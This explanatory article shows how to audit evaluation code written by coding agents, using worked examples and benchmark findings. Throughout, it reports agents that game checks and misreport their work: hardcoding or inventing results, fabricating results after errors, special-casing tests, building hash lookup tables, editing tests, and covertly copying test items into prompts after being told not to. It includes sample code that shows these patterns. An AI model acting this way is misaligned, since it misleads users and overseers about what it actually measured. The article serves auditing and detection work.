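# Auditing AI-written evaluation code for claims it never checked

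## What it means for evaluation code to check a claim

Evaluation code is the software that runs an experiment, scores its output and produces the numbers or verdicts that people report. In machine learning it may be a few dozen lines that ask a model a thousand questions and count the right answers, and in medicine it may compare two groups of patients. Most readers of a result never open this code, although everything they learn about the experiment comes through it.

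Evaluation code is increasingly written by coding agents, which are AI models that write, edit and run code over many steps with little human input. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes users handing such tools a multi-step task, which the system carries out by inspecting files, executing commands and creating or changing documents on its own. One agent can therefore write an experiment, run it and report the result. In the process, it may put a statement that no executed step could have contradicted into the code, a log or the report. Such a statement is an unchecked claim, though it may well be true.

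Agents already write a great deal of research code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff were merging into the company's codebase in May 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and running more experiments than before. Uptake has been slower among social scientists. Only 20% of the 1,260 respondents to the survey in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) had adopted such agents by early 2026.

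Few people read all the code that agents write. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, the astronomer Barnes (2026) observes that an agent can produce thousands of working lines in minutes, while validating them can take days or weeks. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts that researchers gave in the summer of 2025, when most of them still used chatbots. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the generated code to see whether it worked. Only 19.4% mentioned reading it, 2.8% mentioned a suite of tests and 2.0% mentioned a colleague's review. Respondents' confidence in their own verdicts was not reliably related to the checks they described. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) states that "a test you do not read is worthless", so having agents draft the tests as well helps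 little if nobody looks at them.

### From a reported sentence back to the data

Suppose a report contains the sentence "Method A reaches 87% on unseen data", where Method A is a program that learned from old customer messages to tell complaints from everything else. The claim depends on a chain of steps, although it reads like a single fact. An error in any one step can make it wrong, even if all the others are correct.

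The number in the report came from a result file, where the evaluation code stores what it computed. The sentence holds only if that file is for method A, the right measure and a run that is still current. A run can go out of date without anyone noticing. In an example from Barnes, step 8 of a project uses data from step 2. An agent later modifies the step 2 script without telling the researcher, which leaves the step 8 result out of date.

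Many teams keep an experiment tracker, software that logs the settings, code version and scores of each run. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that such a log lets somebody repeat the run under the same configuration, but does not establish that the score came from the portion of the data that the report names. An auditor has to compare the log with the report to find a mismatch. Outsiders often lack even the log. Of the 24 automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's chance choices) or the execution traces that a reader would need to reproduce a run.

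The number in the result file comes from the scoring function, which compares each output with the right answer and counts the matches. This function determines what "87%" means. It might mean 870 of 1,000 messages, or 87% of the messages for which the program gave a readable answer, and those can be very different results. The outputs also need to have come from method A. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *AI for Auto-Research* that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. The 87% would then be a correct score for some other method. Calling the test messages "unseen" is a separate claim about the data, that none of the 1,000 was among the messages from which method A learned.

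The number does not pass through docstrings or tests, but people rely on them when deciding whether to believe it. A docstring is the plain-language description at the head of a function, such as "Scores the model on new messages after removing duplicates". The computer does not execute it, so the function behaves the same whether the description is right or wrong.

A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks whether the result is correct. The part of the test that judges the result is called the test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function that recognizes leap years. Given the year 1900, the function returns "false". The oracle can judge that answer only if it has been given the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. Programmers often write the oracle as an assertion, a line that states a condition and halts the program if the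 condition fails. Which bugs an assertion can expose depends on where its expected value comes from. An assertion based on the calendar rule can expose a faulty function. If the expected value was instead taken from the function's current output, the assertion can expose later changes but not, as Mughal and Bilal stress, an existing bug.

### The counterfactual criterion

With so many links, an auditor needs a rule for deciding which ones support the sentence. One workable rule is that a claim is checked if some step that actually ran would have printed something different had the claim been false. A script does not meet this condition just by finishing without an error, and neither does a test just by passing. Unit tests, which are small tests of single functions, confirm how code behaves, but Barnes writes that "they do not prove that incorrect code would fail".

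The word "unseen" is an example. The five lines below end a script that has already scored method A on the test messages and stored the result as `accuracy`.

```python
train_ids = {row["id"] for row in train}
test_ids = {row["id"] for row in test}
shared = train_ids & test_ids
assert not shared, "test data overlaps training data"
print(f"Method A reaches {accuracy:.0%} on unseen data")
```

The first two lines collect the identification numbers of the training messages and the test messages. The third finds the numbers that occur in both sets, the fourth is an assertion that halts the script if there are any, and the fifth prints the sentence for the report. Now a second version:

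```python
train_ids = {row["id"] for row in train}
test_ids = {row["id"] for row in test} - train_ids
shared = train_ids & test_ids
assert not shared, "test data overlaps training data"
print(f"Method A reaches {accuracy:.0%} on unseen data")
```

The only change is at the end of the second line, where the script now subtracts the training numbers from the test numbers. The subtraction edits only the list of numbers, after scoring, and leaves the messages that method A was scored on unchanged, although it looks like careful cleaning. The third line then searches for training numbers in a set from which the second line has just removed them all, so it finds none, whatever the data.

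On clean data, the two versions print the same sentence. But suppose 200 of the 1,000 test messages were also in the training data. Method A has learned those 200 and gets them all right, along with 670 of the other 800. Its accuracy is 87% overall but only about 84% on the new messages. The first version halts with an error, while the second prints that method A reaches 87% on unseen data.

An auditor can deliberately create overlap between the training and test sets by copying some training messages into the test set, then run the script again. Barnes recommends a similar procedure for unit tests, in which the programmer deliberately breaks the code, for example by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and sees whether a test fails. However, altered code sometimes still gives the right result, so a test that passes after the change may still be sound.

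The criterion also requires that the check "actually ran". Python skips all assertions when started with its optimization option, so under that setting the first version doesn't check the overlap either.

Even when the first version runs in full, it checks only part of the reported sentence. It checks for shared identification numbers. The counting checks the 87% figure without an assertion, since the last line would have printed 80% if method A had got 800 messages right. None of the five lines checks whether the outputs came from method A. A reported sentence usually contains several claims, and an auditor has to apply the criterion to each separately.

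### Severe testing

The criterion has a precedent in the philosophy of science. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has long argued that data can agree with a hypothesis without being evidence for it. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) requires that a hypothesis H agree with the data and that there be a high probability that H would not have passed the test so well if H were false. That probability is the severity of the test. The term comes from Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its conjectures, though Mayo thinks he never worked the notion out adequately. Mayo (2024) says more plainly in a lecture that there is no evidence for a claim if little or nothing has been done that would have found it flawed.

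In the example, the second script has a severity of zero with respect to overlap because it prints the same sentence whether or not the data overlap. The first has a severity of one for any overlap that shows up in the identification numbers. Values in between are common in practice. A script that compared only ten randomly chosen test messages with the training data would be a fairly severe test for heavy contamination, since it would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of 200 copied messages. It would barely test for slight contamination, because with only five copied messages the chance would fall to about 5%.

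A test's severity is always relative to a particular way the claim could be wrong. In Mayo's example, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, and so makes the rival hypothesis that 90% of swans are white look far better by comparison. But it does almost nothing to rule out 30%, or any of the other possible percentages. Similarly, the first script rules out shared identification numbers, but the same message could still be in both data sets under two different numbers.

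Many Bayesians reject Mayo's view. They hold that, once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable those data are under each competing hypothesis, and that the severity of the procedure adds nothing. The disagreement matters when a researcher tries twenty variants and reports the best one, but it doesn't matter for the second script. That script's output is equally probable with and without overlap, so the ratio of the two probabilities is one, and these Bayesians would also say the output is no evidence either way.

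Others have applied this idea to evaluating algorithms. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) treats it as a scientific hypothesis that an algorithm predicts what its makers intend, and proposes a test that the algorithm would very probably fail if the hypothesis were false.

### False, unchecked and badly designed

Audits often fail to distinguish three findings that call for different responses. The first is that a claim is false, as when a report gives method A's score on new messages as 87% and the actual score is 84%. The response is to correct the figure.

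A claim can also be true even though no step checked it. Suppose the team used the second script, and its training and test messages happen not to overlap. The printed sentence is then correct, but the team has no more evidence for it than if the messages had overlapped. The team needs to run a real check, after which the sentence may stand unchanged. An auditor who calls such a claim false or fabricated goes beyond the evidence. It would also be a mistake to repeat the run, get 87% again and treat the whole sentence as confirmed, because a repeat run on overlapping data would reproduce the inflated score too.

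A claim can pass every check and still suffer from poor experimental design, which is a separate problem. If 870 of the 1,000 test messages are not complaints, a program that always answers "not a complaint" would score 87%, the same as method A. The evaluation code used unseen data, counted correctly, and would have printed a different number if the score had been different, but the result still gives no reason to prefer method A to a program that ignores the messages.

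Ding and colleagues describe a real case from social science, where some researchers use language models in place of human participants. Replication audits found that the effects in these simulations point in the right direction but are systematically too large. Even if researchers log every step and rerun the experiment, the effect size will be wrong each time, because the simulated participants differ from people. Researchers can expose the error only by comparing the results with data from real people, not by adding more assertions to the code.

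None of these findings implies that anyone meant to deceive. The question of intent arises most often with reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the work it stands for. Developers train many models by rewarding them when their code passes automatic tests, and some models have learned to pass without solving the task. In a November 2025 note, NIST, the US standards agency, cites evaluations in which models modified the tests or the scoring code, or obtained the answers used to check their work. NIST argues that a solution that violates the evaluator's intent undermines the validity of the measurement, whether or not the model understood the violation. The extra subtraction in the second script could be the work of an agent that had learned to make assertions pass, or of a person who mistakenly thought it would remove duplicates. An auditor can establish that the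 assertion checks nothing without knowing which of them wrote it.

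## Results the experiment did not produce

Method A's 87% came from counting right answers, even in the script whose overlap check could not fail. Coding agents also write result files containing numbers that did not come from any measurement. These files look like any others because a result file usually records a value but not how it was produced.

### How an unmeasured number gets in

The most direct way is a literal value, a number that someone typed into the code. Programmers call this hardcoding.

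```python
results = {"method": "A", "accuracy": 0.87}  # demo values
with open("results.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump(results, f)
```

The first line creates a record with the accuracy already in it, and the other two save it. The script never opens the messages or runs method A. Such lines often start out innocently, because a programmer who is building a chart needs some file to draw before the experiment has finished. They do harm when the real run fails or never takes place, and the placeholder stays. One variant is harder to spot:

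```python
runs = [random.gauss(0.87, 0.005) for seed in range(5)]
results = {"accuracy": mean(runs), "spread": stdev(runs)}
```

The code draws five numbers from a bell curve centred on 0.87 and stores their average and spread. The numbers look like results from five repeated runs that differ slightly, and a search of the code for the published average will probably find nothing.

A number can also come from a real computation on invented data.

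```python
try:
    data = pd.read_csv("messages.csv")
except FileNotFoundError:
    data = make_example_messages(1000)
accuracy = score(method_a, data)
```

Python attempts the step under `try` and, if the file is missing, runs the step under `except`. Method A still runs in that case, and the scoring function still counts its right answers, but the messages come from a function that the agent wrote. That function might put the word "refund" into every complaint. The accuracy then depends on how easy the invented messages are, and the report is wrong if it presents the score as a result on customer messages. Synthetic data does have good uses, such as testing whether a method recovers a pattern that researchers planted.

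The third way is an error handler that returns a default.

```python
def predict(message):
    try:
        return method_a(message)
    except Exception:
        return "not a complaint"
```

Suppose the file with method A's learned parameters is missing, so every call to method A fails. The function then returns "not a complaint" for all 1,000 test examples. Since 870 of them are not complaints, the script prints an accuracy of 87% for method A, even though method A made none of the predictions.

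The last two scripts contain silent fallbacks, which means that when data is missing or an error occurs, they continue with an invented or default value. This is sensible in most software. For example, a shop's website should still show the goods when it cannot load a customer's name. But in evaluation code, the substitute value is averaged with the real measurements.

### What agents have done

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) documents a case of hardcoding in detail. The benchmark's 461 tasks come from 51 published AI papers. For each task, an agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the key scripts removed, and must run the experiment. One task involved a system in which several machines, such as cars, pool their sensor data to detect objects. The agent had to measure how well detection held up when the machines' estimates of their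 own positions were off by up to 0.6 metres.

An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a Python evaluation script structured like the original. It also wrote a shell script that ran the evaluation and then created result files with hard-coded precision values for each level of error. An auditor who read only the Python file would have found a plausible implementation of the experiment. To find the fault, the auditor would have had to search the project for every line that writes to a result file.

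The benchmark's monitor, an AI model that reads the agent's log, detected the substitution. It checks for fake, hardcoded or placeholder data, but it also flags agents that open the original paper or use version control to look at other versions of the code. Because its failure counts include all of these, they don't measure the rate of fabrication.

Checking whether the code runs would have been a poor substitute for the monitor because, as Kon and colleagues point out, a mock implementation can run without errors. They ran 56 of the attempts by an agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model. About 27% ran without errors, but none of those adequately implemented the experiment.

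Jamie Twiss of Carrington Labs tested how coding assistants respond to an impossible task, and described the results in a guest article for *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026. The summary *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) says Twiss asked them to fix code that refers to a column missing from its data table. No edit can supply the missing data, so a useful answer points out that the column does not exist or adds a check for it. AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026) reports that Twiss tried nine versions of ChatGPT and Claude. GPT-4 succeeded in 10 of 10 trials and GPT-4.1 in 9 of 10, while GPT-5 gave a plausible but incorrect solution every time.

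The proposed explanation is that developers trained newer models on whether users accepted the code, which could favour code that runs over code that stops with an error. The test cannot confirm this because the model versions differ in many other ways. It also covers only one bug and a few trials per model, and GPT-5 is now old too. The test's strength is that the data had no correct column, so any code that ran and filled in the values must have taken them from somewhere else.

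Labels can also be missing. *GenoMAS* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a team of AI agents that searches for genes associated with diseases and other traits. The agents must infer each patient's trait from inconsistently formatted records, some of them free text. Suppose the records for one group of patients do not show who has the disease, and an agent assigns the labels at random. The gene measurements would still be real, and the statistical analysis would run and might well return a list of genes.

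A general quality score could easily miss a column of random labels. Liu and colleagues grade prepared data against a reference dataset by multiplying the overlap in columns, the overlap in patients, and the average correlation between matching columns. Gene datasets typically have more than 20,000 columns. If the average weights all columns equally, one column of random labels lowers it by only about 0.005%, although every conclusion about the disease depends on that column. An auditor therefore needs to compare the labels with the original records separately.

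### How often it happens

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. The benchmark has 201 research tasks from machine learning workshops, but the 80% comes from only ten of them. In eight of the ten, the results reported by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used synthesized or placeholder data. The researchers chose the ten as suitable for testing experiments, so they were not a random sample. Even a random sample of ten would give a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now long out of date.

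An AI judge with access to the code and logs identified the eight cases. In a separate analysis, Chen and colleagues counted results as faked if the agent had made up the data, measurements or outcomes, or had never performed the experiment. A second category covered methods that a paper described but the code did not implement. Each problem appeared in more than half of the ten papers from each of two automated research systems. Human annotators confirmed the cases but looked only at evidence that AI judges had flagged, so they could reject false alarms but were unlikely to find a faked result that the judges had missed.

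The logs also showed that the agent typically fabricated results after an error in running the experiment, such as a missing software package. It did this even when explicitly told not to fabricate. Failed runs are therefore a good place for an auditor to start. If the log shows a crash but the report still has a complete table, the numbers must have come from somewhere else.

A larger study, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that the rates depend heavily on the agent. The researchers gave three coding agents 13 computer science topics each, with three attempts per topic. This setup, called ResearchArena, produced 117 papers, 39 from each agent. Two of the researchers jointly compared every paper with its code, logs and result files.

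| Agent and model | Papers that did not match their files | Papers with too little evidence | Average hours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI), GPT-5.4 | 5% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic), Opus 4.6 | 31% | 26% | 13.0 |
| Kimi Code (Moonshot AI), K2.5 | 77% | 82% | 4.1 |

Zhang and colleagues use "fabricated results" more broadly than the phrase suggests. The first column of figures covers papers whose numbers differ from the result files or logs, papers that describe components missing from the code, and papers that describe settings different from those the agent used. One Claude Code paper claimed tests on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. Zhang and colleagues also count invented references as fabricated results, but report their rate separately.

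Some of the mismatches came from invented results. In one Kimi Code project, the code contained hardcoded benchmark statistics and generated the results of individual "runs" by sampling around them, much like the script with the bell curve. The published figures followed the hardcoded values almost exactly. Because the paper and the saved results both came from the same constants, an auditor who compared only those two might have found that the numbers matched and missed the fault in the code that produced them.

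Codex's rate was low partly because it attempted less. It planned about 6 experiments per paper, compared with 13 for Kimi Code, and often presented its papers as small pilot studies. This helps readers who need to know whether the numbers are genuine, but 41% of its papers still had too little evidence.

The figures for Claude Code, 80% in 2025 and 31% in 2026, do not show that it improved, because the two studies used different tasks and counted different things. The developers have since replaced all three models tested in ResearchArena with newer ones, so its rates describe the agents of early 2026.

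### Making the script stop

A programmer can prevent many silent fallbacks by removing the code that rescues the run.

```python
data = pd.read_csv("messages.csv")
if len(data) != 1000 or data["label"].isna().any():
    raise ValueError("messages or labels are missing")
predictions = [method_a(text) for text in data["text"]]
```

The first line now stops the script if the file does not exist. The next two stop it if the file has the wrong number of messages or any message lacks a label. They use `raise` because Python can skip assertions. In the last line, an error in method A also ends the run.

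In a long experiment, a model may fail on a few inputs for ordinary reasons, so stopping at the first error can be too strict. The script can instead record those failures and print their number beside the score. The researchers should decide before the run whether a failure counts as a wrong answer, since the choice can change the result.

An auditor can test for fallbacks without understanding all the code. The auditor copies the project to a new folder, deletes old results and saved intermediate files, renames the data file and runs everything again. The script should stop with an error and leave no new result. If it produces a score anyway, the score did not come from that file. Shell scripts need particular attention because by default they continue after a command fails. The script in the EXP-Bench case could well have written its precision values with no data present.

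A similar test detects error handlers that substitute default answers when a method fails. The auditor replaces the body of method A with a line that always raises an error. If the script still prints an accuracy, it is scoring those default answers.

### Control runs

A script can read its data, run the method and still report a number that depends on neither. An auditor can detect this with a control run, where the auditor knows the correct outcome in advance.

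Suppose a script reports that a method answers 87% of 200 yes/no questions correctly, and that the right answer is "yes" for 100 of them and "no" for the other 100. The auditor shuffles the column of right answers in the data file and runs the script again. The method's answers now have no connection with the labels, so it should score about 50%. Chance will move the score a little. The standard error, which gives the typical size of that movement, is

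√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of shuffles should therefore give a score between 43% and 57%. A score of 87% would be more than ten standard errors above 50%. If the script still prints it, its output does not depend on the right answers, and it is not measuring accuracy.

If the method learns from labelled examples, the auditor should shuffle the labels before the script divides the data into training and test sets, so that the control can reveal overlap between the two. If 40 of the 200 test questions are also in the training data, the method may memorise their shuffled answers and get all 40 right, along with about half of the other 160. It would then score about 60%, almost three standard errors above chance. Averaging 20 separate shuffles would cut the standard error to about 0.8 points, making chance an unlikely explanation for such a score.

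A constant predictor, which gives the same answer every time, is an even more exact control. If it always answers "yes", it must get exactly 100 of the 200 questions right. Its score doesn't depend on chance, so a script that prints 52% has lost or miscounted some questions. On that lopsided set of customer messages, the control should score 87%, so the auditor can see that method A's 87% might also consist of default answers.

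Some evaluations give an agent a task, such as repairing a program, and then inspect the final state. The equivalent control is a do-nothing agent, which stops without changing anything. It should fail every task except those where doing nothing is correct. If it passes any others, the scoring code may be accepting the starting state as a solution or treating a missing answer as a success.

Readers who cannot run the code can sometimes use a paper's own baselines as controls. One human reviewer for Chen and colleagues noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 in an AI-written paper, when it should have been close to 0.5, and suspected fabrication. Such a score is more suspicious when the test has more items. It is more than four standard errors above chance on 200 balanced questions, but only 1.3 standard errors above chance on 20, which is unremarkable.

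The table below shows the results that three checks would give for four versions of the 200-question script. In the last column, the auditor has made the method raise an error on every question.

| Script | Data file removed | Labels shuffled | Method made to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound script | Stops | About 50% | Stops |
| Runs the method, then saves a typed-in 87% | Stops | **87%** | Stops |
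| Invents data if the file is missing | **Prints a score** | About 50% | Stops |
| Answers "yes" after an error | Stops | About 50% | **Prints 50%** |

Each faulty script fails a different check and passes two others, so an auditor who used only the shuffled-label check would miss both fallbacks.

### What control runs miss

A single shuffle of the labels can miss a small fault that repeated shuffles would reveal. Suppose the scoring code counts every failed call as a right answer, and the method fails on 20 of the 200 questions. With shuffled labels, the script marks those 20 correct, along with about 90 of the other 180, which makes 55%. That is only 1.4 standard errors above chance, so one shuffle would probably not raise suspicion, although the fault can add up to 10 points to the reported score.

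Other faults don't change the control results, however often the auditor reruns the controls. For example, a script might drop questions where the method gave no readable answer. If it drops 40 of 200 questions and the method gets 139 of the remaining 160 right, the script reports 87%, although the method answered only about 70% of all the questions correctly. With shuffled labels, the script still prints about 50%, and the constant predictor still scores exactly 50% because all its answers are readable. The auditor can find this fault by comparing the number of scored items with the number in the data file.

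Invented data can pass every check in the table if an earlier script saved it under the name of the real file. The evaluation code then stops when the file is missing, gives 50% when the labels are shuffled, and correctly measures performance on invented customer messages. To detect this, the auditor has to trace the file to its source, for example by comparing it with the publisher's copy. Randomly drawn labels are easier to detect because shuffling them changes little. If a gene analysis finds equally strong associations before and after a shuffle, it provides no evidence that its labels carry information about the disease.

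Control runs also work only if the code treats them like any other run. A script that detects the control's inputs and returns the expected score would pass. An auditor can make this harder by choosing the shuffle only after the agent has finished.

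## Code fitted to the tests it can see

A coding agent can often see the tests used to judge its work. It edits the code, runs the tests, checks which ones failed and edits again. In this loop, any change that makes a failing test pass looks like progress, even if it brings the code no closer to what the user asked for.

In the example below, the user wants a function that returns the share of questions a method got right, counting unreadable answers as wrong. The user supplies two tests:

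```python
assert accuracy(["yes", "no", None, "yes"], ["yes", "no", "no", "yes"]) == 0.75
assert accuracy(["no", "no"], ["yes", "no"]) == 0.5
```

The first list in each test holds the method's answers, with `None` for an unreadable one, and the second holds the right answers. The agent writes a function that skips unreadable answers. It fails the first test, because it returns 3 out of 3 where the test expects 3 out of 4. The agent then adds an `if` statement at the top:

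```python
def accuracy(answers, truth):
    if None in answers and len(answers) == 4:
        return 0.75
    readable = [(a, t) for a, t in zip(answers, truth) if a is not None]
    return sum(a == t for a, t in readable) / len(readable)
```

Both tests now pass, but the function still skips unreadable answers in lists of any other length. Skipping them raised the score from about 70% to 87% in the 200-question example. The added lines recognise a particular test input and return its expected answer, which is called special-casing.

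### Other routes to a pass

A lookup table extends special-casing to every visible test. It stores each test input with its expected output, so the program looks up the answer instead of computing it.

An agent can also change how its code is tested by deleting a failing test, altering an expected value or rewriting the scoring script. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found agents that left the tests alone, as instructed, but still bypassed them. Some wrote code that returned an object whose equality check was always true, so it matched any expected value. Others wrote functions that counted their calls and gave different answers to the same input on different calls. Passing is even easier for an agent that writes its own tests, because it can write tests that cannot fail.

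Sometimes the check is so shallow that the agent can pass it without editing anything. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task that required a trained classifier and three measures of its performance. An agent running DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and worked out that it never loaded the classifier. The agent then submitted an empty model file with plausible invented scores, which passed every automated check.

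### Test items copied into a prompt

Many classifiers now consist of a language model and a prompt with a few labelled examples. One developer noticed that such a classifier kept failing certain test cases, and asked a coding assistant to add new examples of unusual messages to the prompt. The assistant instead copied the failing test cases into the prompt. When the developer objected, the assistant copied them again in a form that was harder to spot, and it followed the request only after several more complaints.

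The developer then recreated the situation as an experiment with a spam classifier. The developer gave each model the classifier's prompt and the 20 test messages with their labels, told it that the classifier scored about 75%, and asked for about ten more diverse examples. In a second message, the developer complained that some of the new examples were identical to test cases. The developer ran 20 trials with each of four models, 80 in total.

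| Model | Runs with copied test messages | Of these, disclosed the copying | Of these, copied again after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 | 4 |

A score of 75% means the classifier got five of the 20 messages wrong. Adding those five and their answers to the prompt could raise the score to 100% without making the classifier any better on new messages, because the model can copy the answers from the prompt.

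The trials covered one prompt and few runs. A model that copies in one run out of ten has about a 12% chance of producing 20 clean runs, so the zeros do not show that GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 never copy. Sonnet 5 also wrote some examples that closely followed the pattern of test messages without repeating them. An auditor who compares the wording of the prompt with the test set will find copies and near-copies, but may miss these imitations.

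GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 also received the complaint in the clean runs, where it was false, and neither disputed it. An agent's admission that it copied test items is therefore weak evidence that it did, and the auditor should compare the files.

Users can cause this problem by asking only for a better score. *Chasing the Public Score* describes a small classification task in which the agent could see the evaluation file's labels. When a user kept pressing for a higher score, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited those labels within ten rounds.

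### Tests that contradict the specification

Passing a normal test doesn't prove that the agent solved the problem. Zhong and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making honest passes impossible. They took tasks from two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short algorithm problems) and SWE-bench (real bugs in open-source software), and had a language model alter the tests to conflict with the written specification. One version makes a single expected value wrong, and the other repeats a test with a different expected result. The agent's instructions are to follow the specification and to stop and report any flawed test. Any pass therefore means the agent broke the specification, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

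GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong value, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by modifying the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also used special-casing, false equality and call counting. An auditor who looked only for edited test files would have caught most of the Claude models' cheating but missed much of GPT-5's.

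The design gives unusually clean labels, and Zhong and colleagues discarded SWE-bench tasks whose altered tests still accepted the original fix or an empty one. But the cheating rates come from 2025 agents that had no honest way to pass, so they don't indicate how often an agent cheats when the tests are right.

### Tests that the agent never sees

Held-out tests check the same requirements as the visible tests, but the agent never sees them, so code that only looks up answers for the visible inputs should fail them. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) combined held-out tests with two other detectors on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. It held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. It also flagged any edit to the test files and used AI models to judge whether the final code was a legitimate attempt. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

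The agents rarely hardcoded answers on the 145 problems with clear statements. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, did so once, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did so three times, and Google's Gemini CLI never did. Hardcoding was far more common on the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hardcoded answers to four of these, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but ImpossibleBench reports a similar pattern. An auditor who finds a faulty test should then check how the code passes it.

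Each detector made mistakes. The edit detector flagged Gemini CLI when it deleted the test files after passing, which it sometimes did, probably to tidy up. The held-out tests missed three Claude Code solutions that passed them all with a shortcut that happened to suit the available cases. The AI judges did best on the clear problems, and Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little to the judges' results.

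Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, turned held-out tests into a measurement. Their 30 tasks ask an agent to build a whole program, from a small parser for data files to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features as a user would. In a database, for example, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test does both at once. The measure is

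Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

A program that passes 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out tests has a Δ of 65 percentage points. Agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests in nearly every task, so those tests barely distinguished good programs from bad ones.

Δ grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the value that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest Δ was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, size alone is a poor predictor of Δ for any single run (R² = 0.21).

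Their explanation is that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of features. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, and one with 40 features has 780. The number of visible tests barely changed, averaging 53 per task for the small programs and 54 for the large ones.

The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for the processor. Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" computed a hash of the input, a short fingerprint practically unique to that text, and used it to look up the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

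Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it kept the table and discarded the compiler.

### When a gap is an honest failure

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but a program can also fail held-out tests because the agent tried to meet the requirement and could not. They reply that their held-out tests check only what the specification requires, so a compliant program would pass both sets. This establishes that a program with a large Δ does not meet the specification, but it is little evidence of whether the agent exploited the tests.

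Their own results support the objection. They found that deliberate exploits were rare in the generated programs. Far more often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together, as in the database with a Δ of 65 points. They also used a different set of tests on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its Δ was 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. The tests used in its development had never covered invalid programs, so this looks more like a gap in testing than an exploit.

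The counts in EvilGenie are similar. On the clear problems, nine solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Four of the nine were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three used a crude shortcut, such as printing 0 for every large input, and only two contained hardcoded answers.

Δ is enough to tell an auditor whether a visible score overstates the quality of the code. The auditor needs more evidence to conclude that the agent fitted its code to the tests, and the best source is the code itself. A test's expected value written into a branch is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

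Small changes to the visible tests can also distinguish a lookup table from a real but incomplete compiler. If the auditor adds a comment to one of the C test programs, a real compiler produces the same result, but the program's hash changes, so the lookup table no longer finds the answer. A compiler that fails when two features are combined should still pass the altered single-feature tests.

The agent's log may show how it arrived at the code. Thaman found that models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes with an exploit, often describing the exploit as a sensible way to save time. The other 28% had no explicit rationale, so the lack of one in a log doesn't rule out an exploit.

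The size of the gap between public and held-out scores helps identify reward hacking when honest runs are available for comparison. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three kinds of prediction task on invented tables of data. Each task had a planted shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on held-out data. In one, records from the same user or device appeared in both the training and public test data, so an agent could look up part of the answer. On the task scored by accuracy, runs that AI judges labelled as reward hacking had a median gap of 25 points, against 0.5 points for the others. Most of the other runs also did slightly worse on held-out data, so a small gap is normal. The judges had seen the held-out scores, so the comparison is partly circular.

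Small test sets add noise. SpecBench's SQL database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each failure moves Δ by 9 points.

### Whether stronger models do it more

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits but that the evidence on frequency is mixed. The studies it draws on disagree partly because they count different things.

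| Source | What it counts | Pattern among stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes on tests that contradict the specification | More, except among newer Claude models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Δ on large programming tasks | Less |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hardcoded answers and edited tests | Less among Claude reasoning models |
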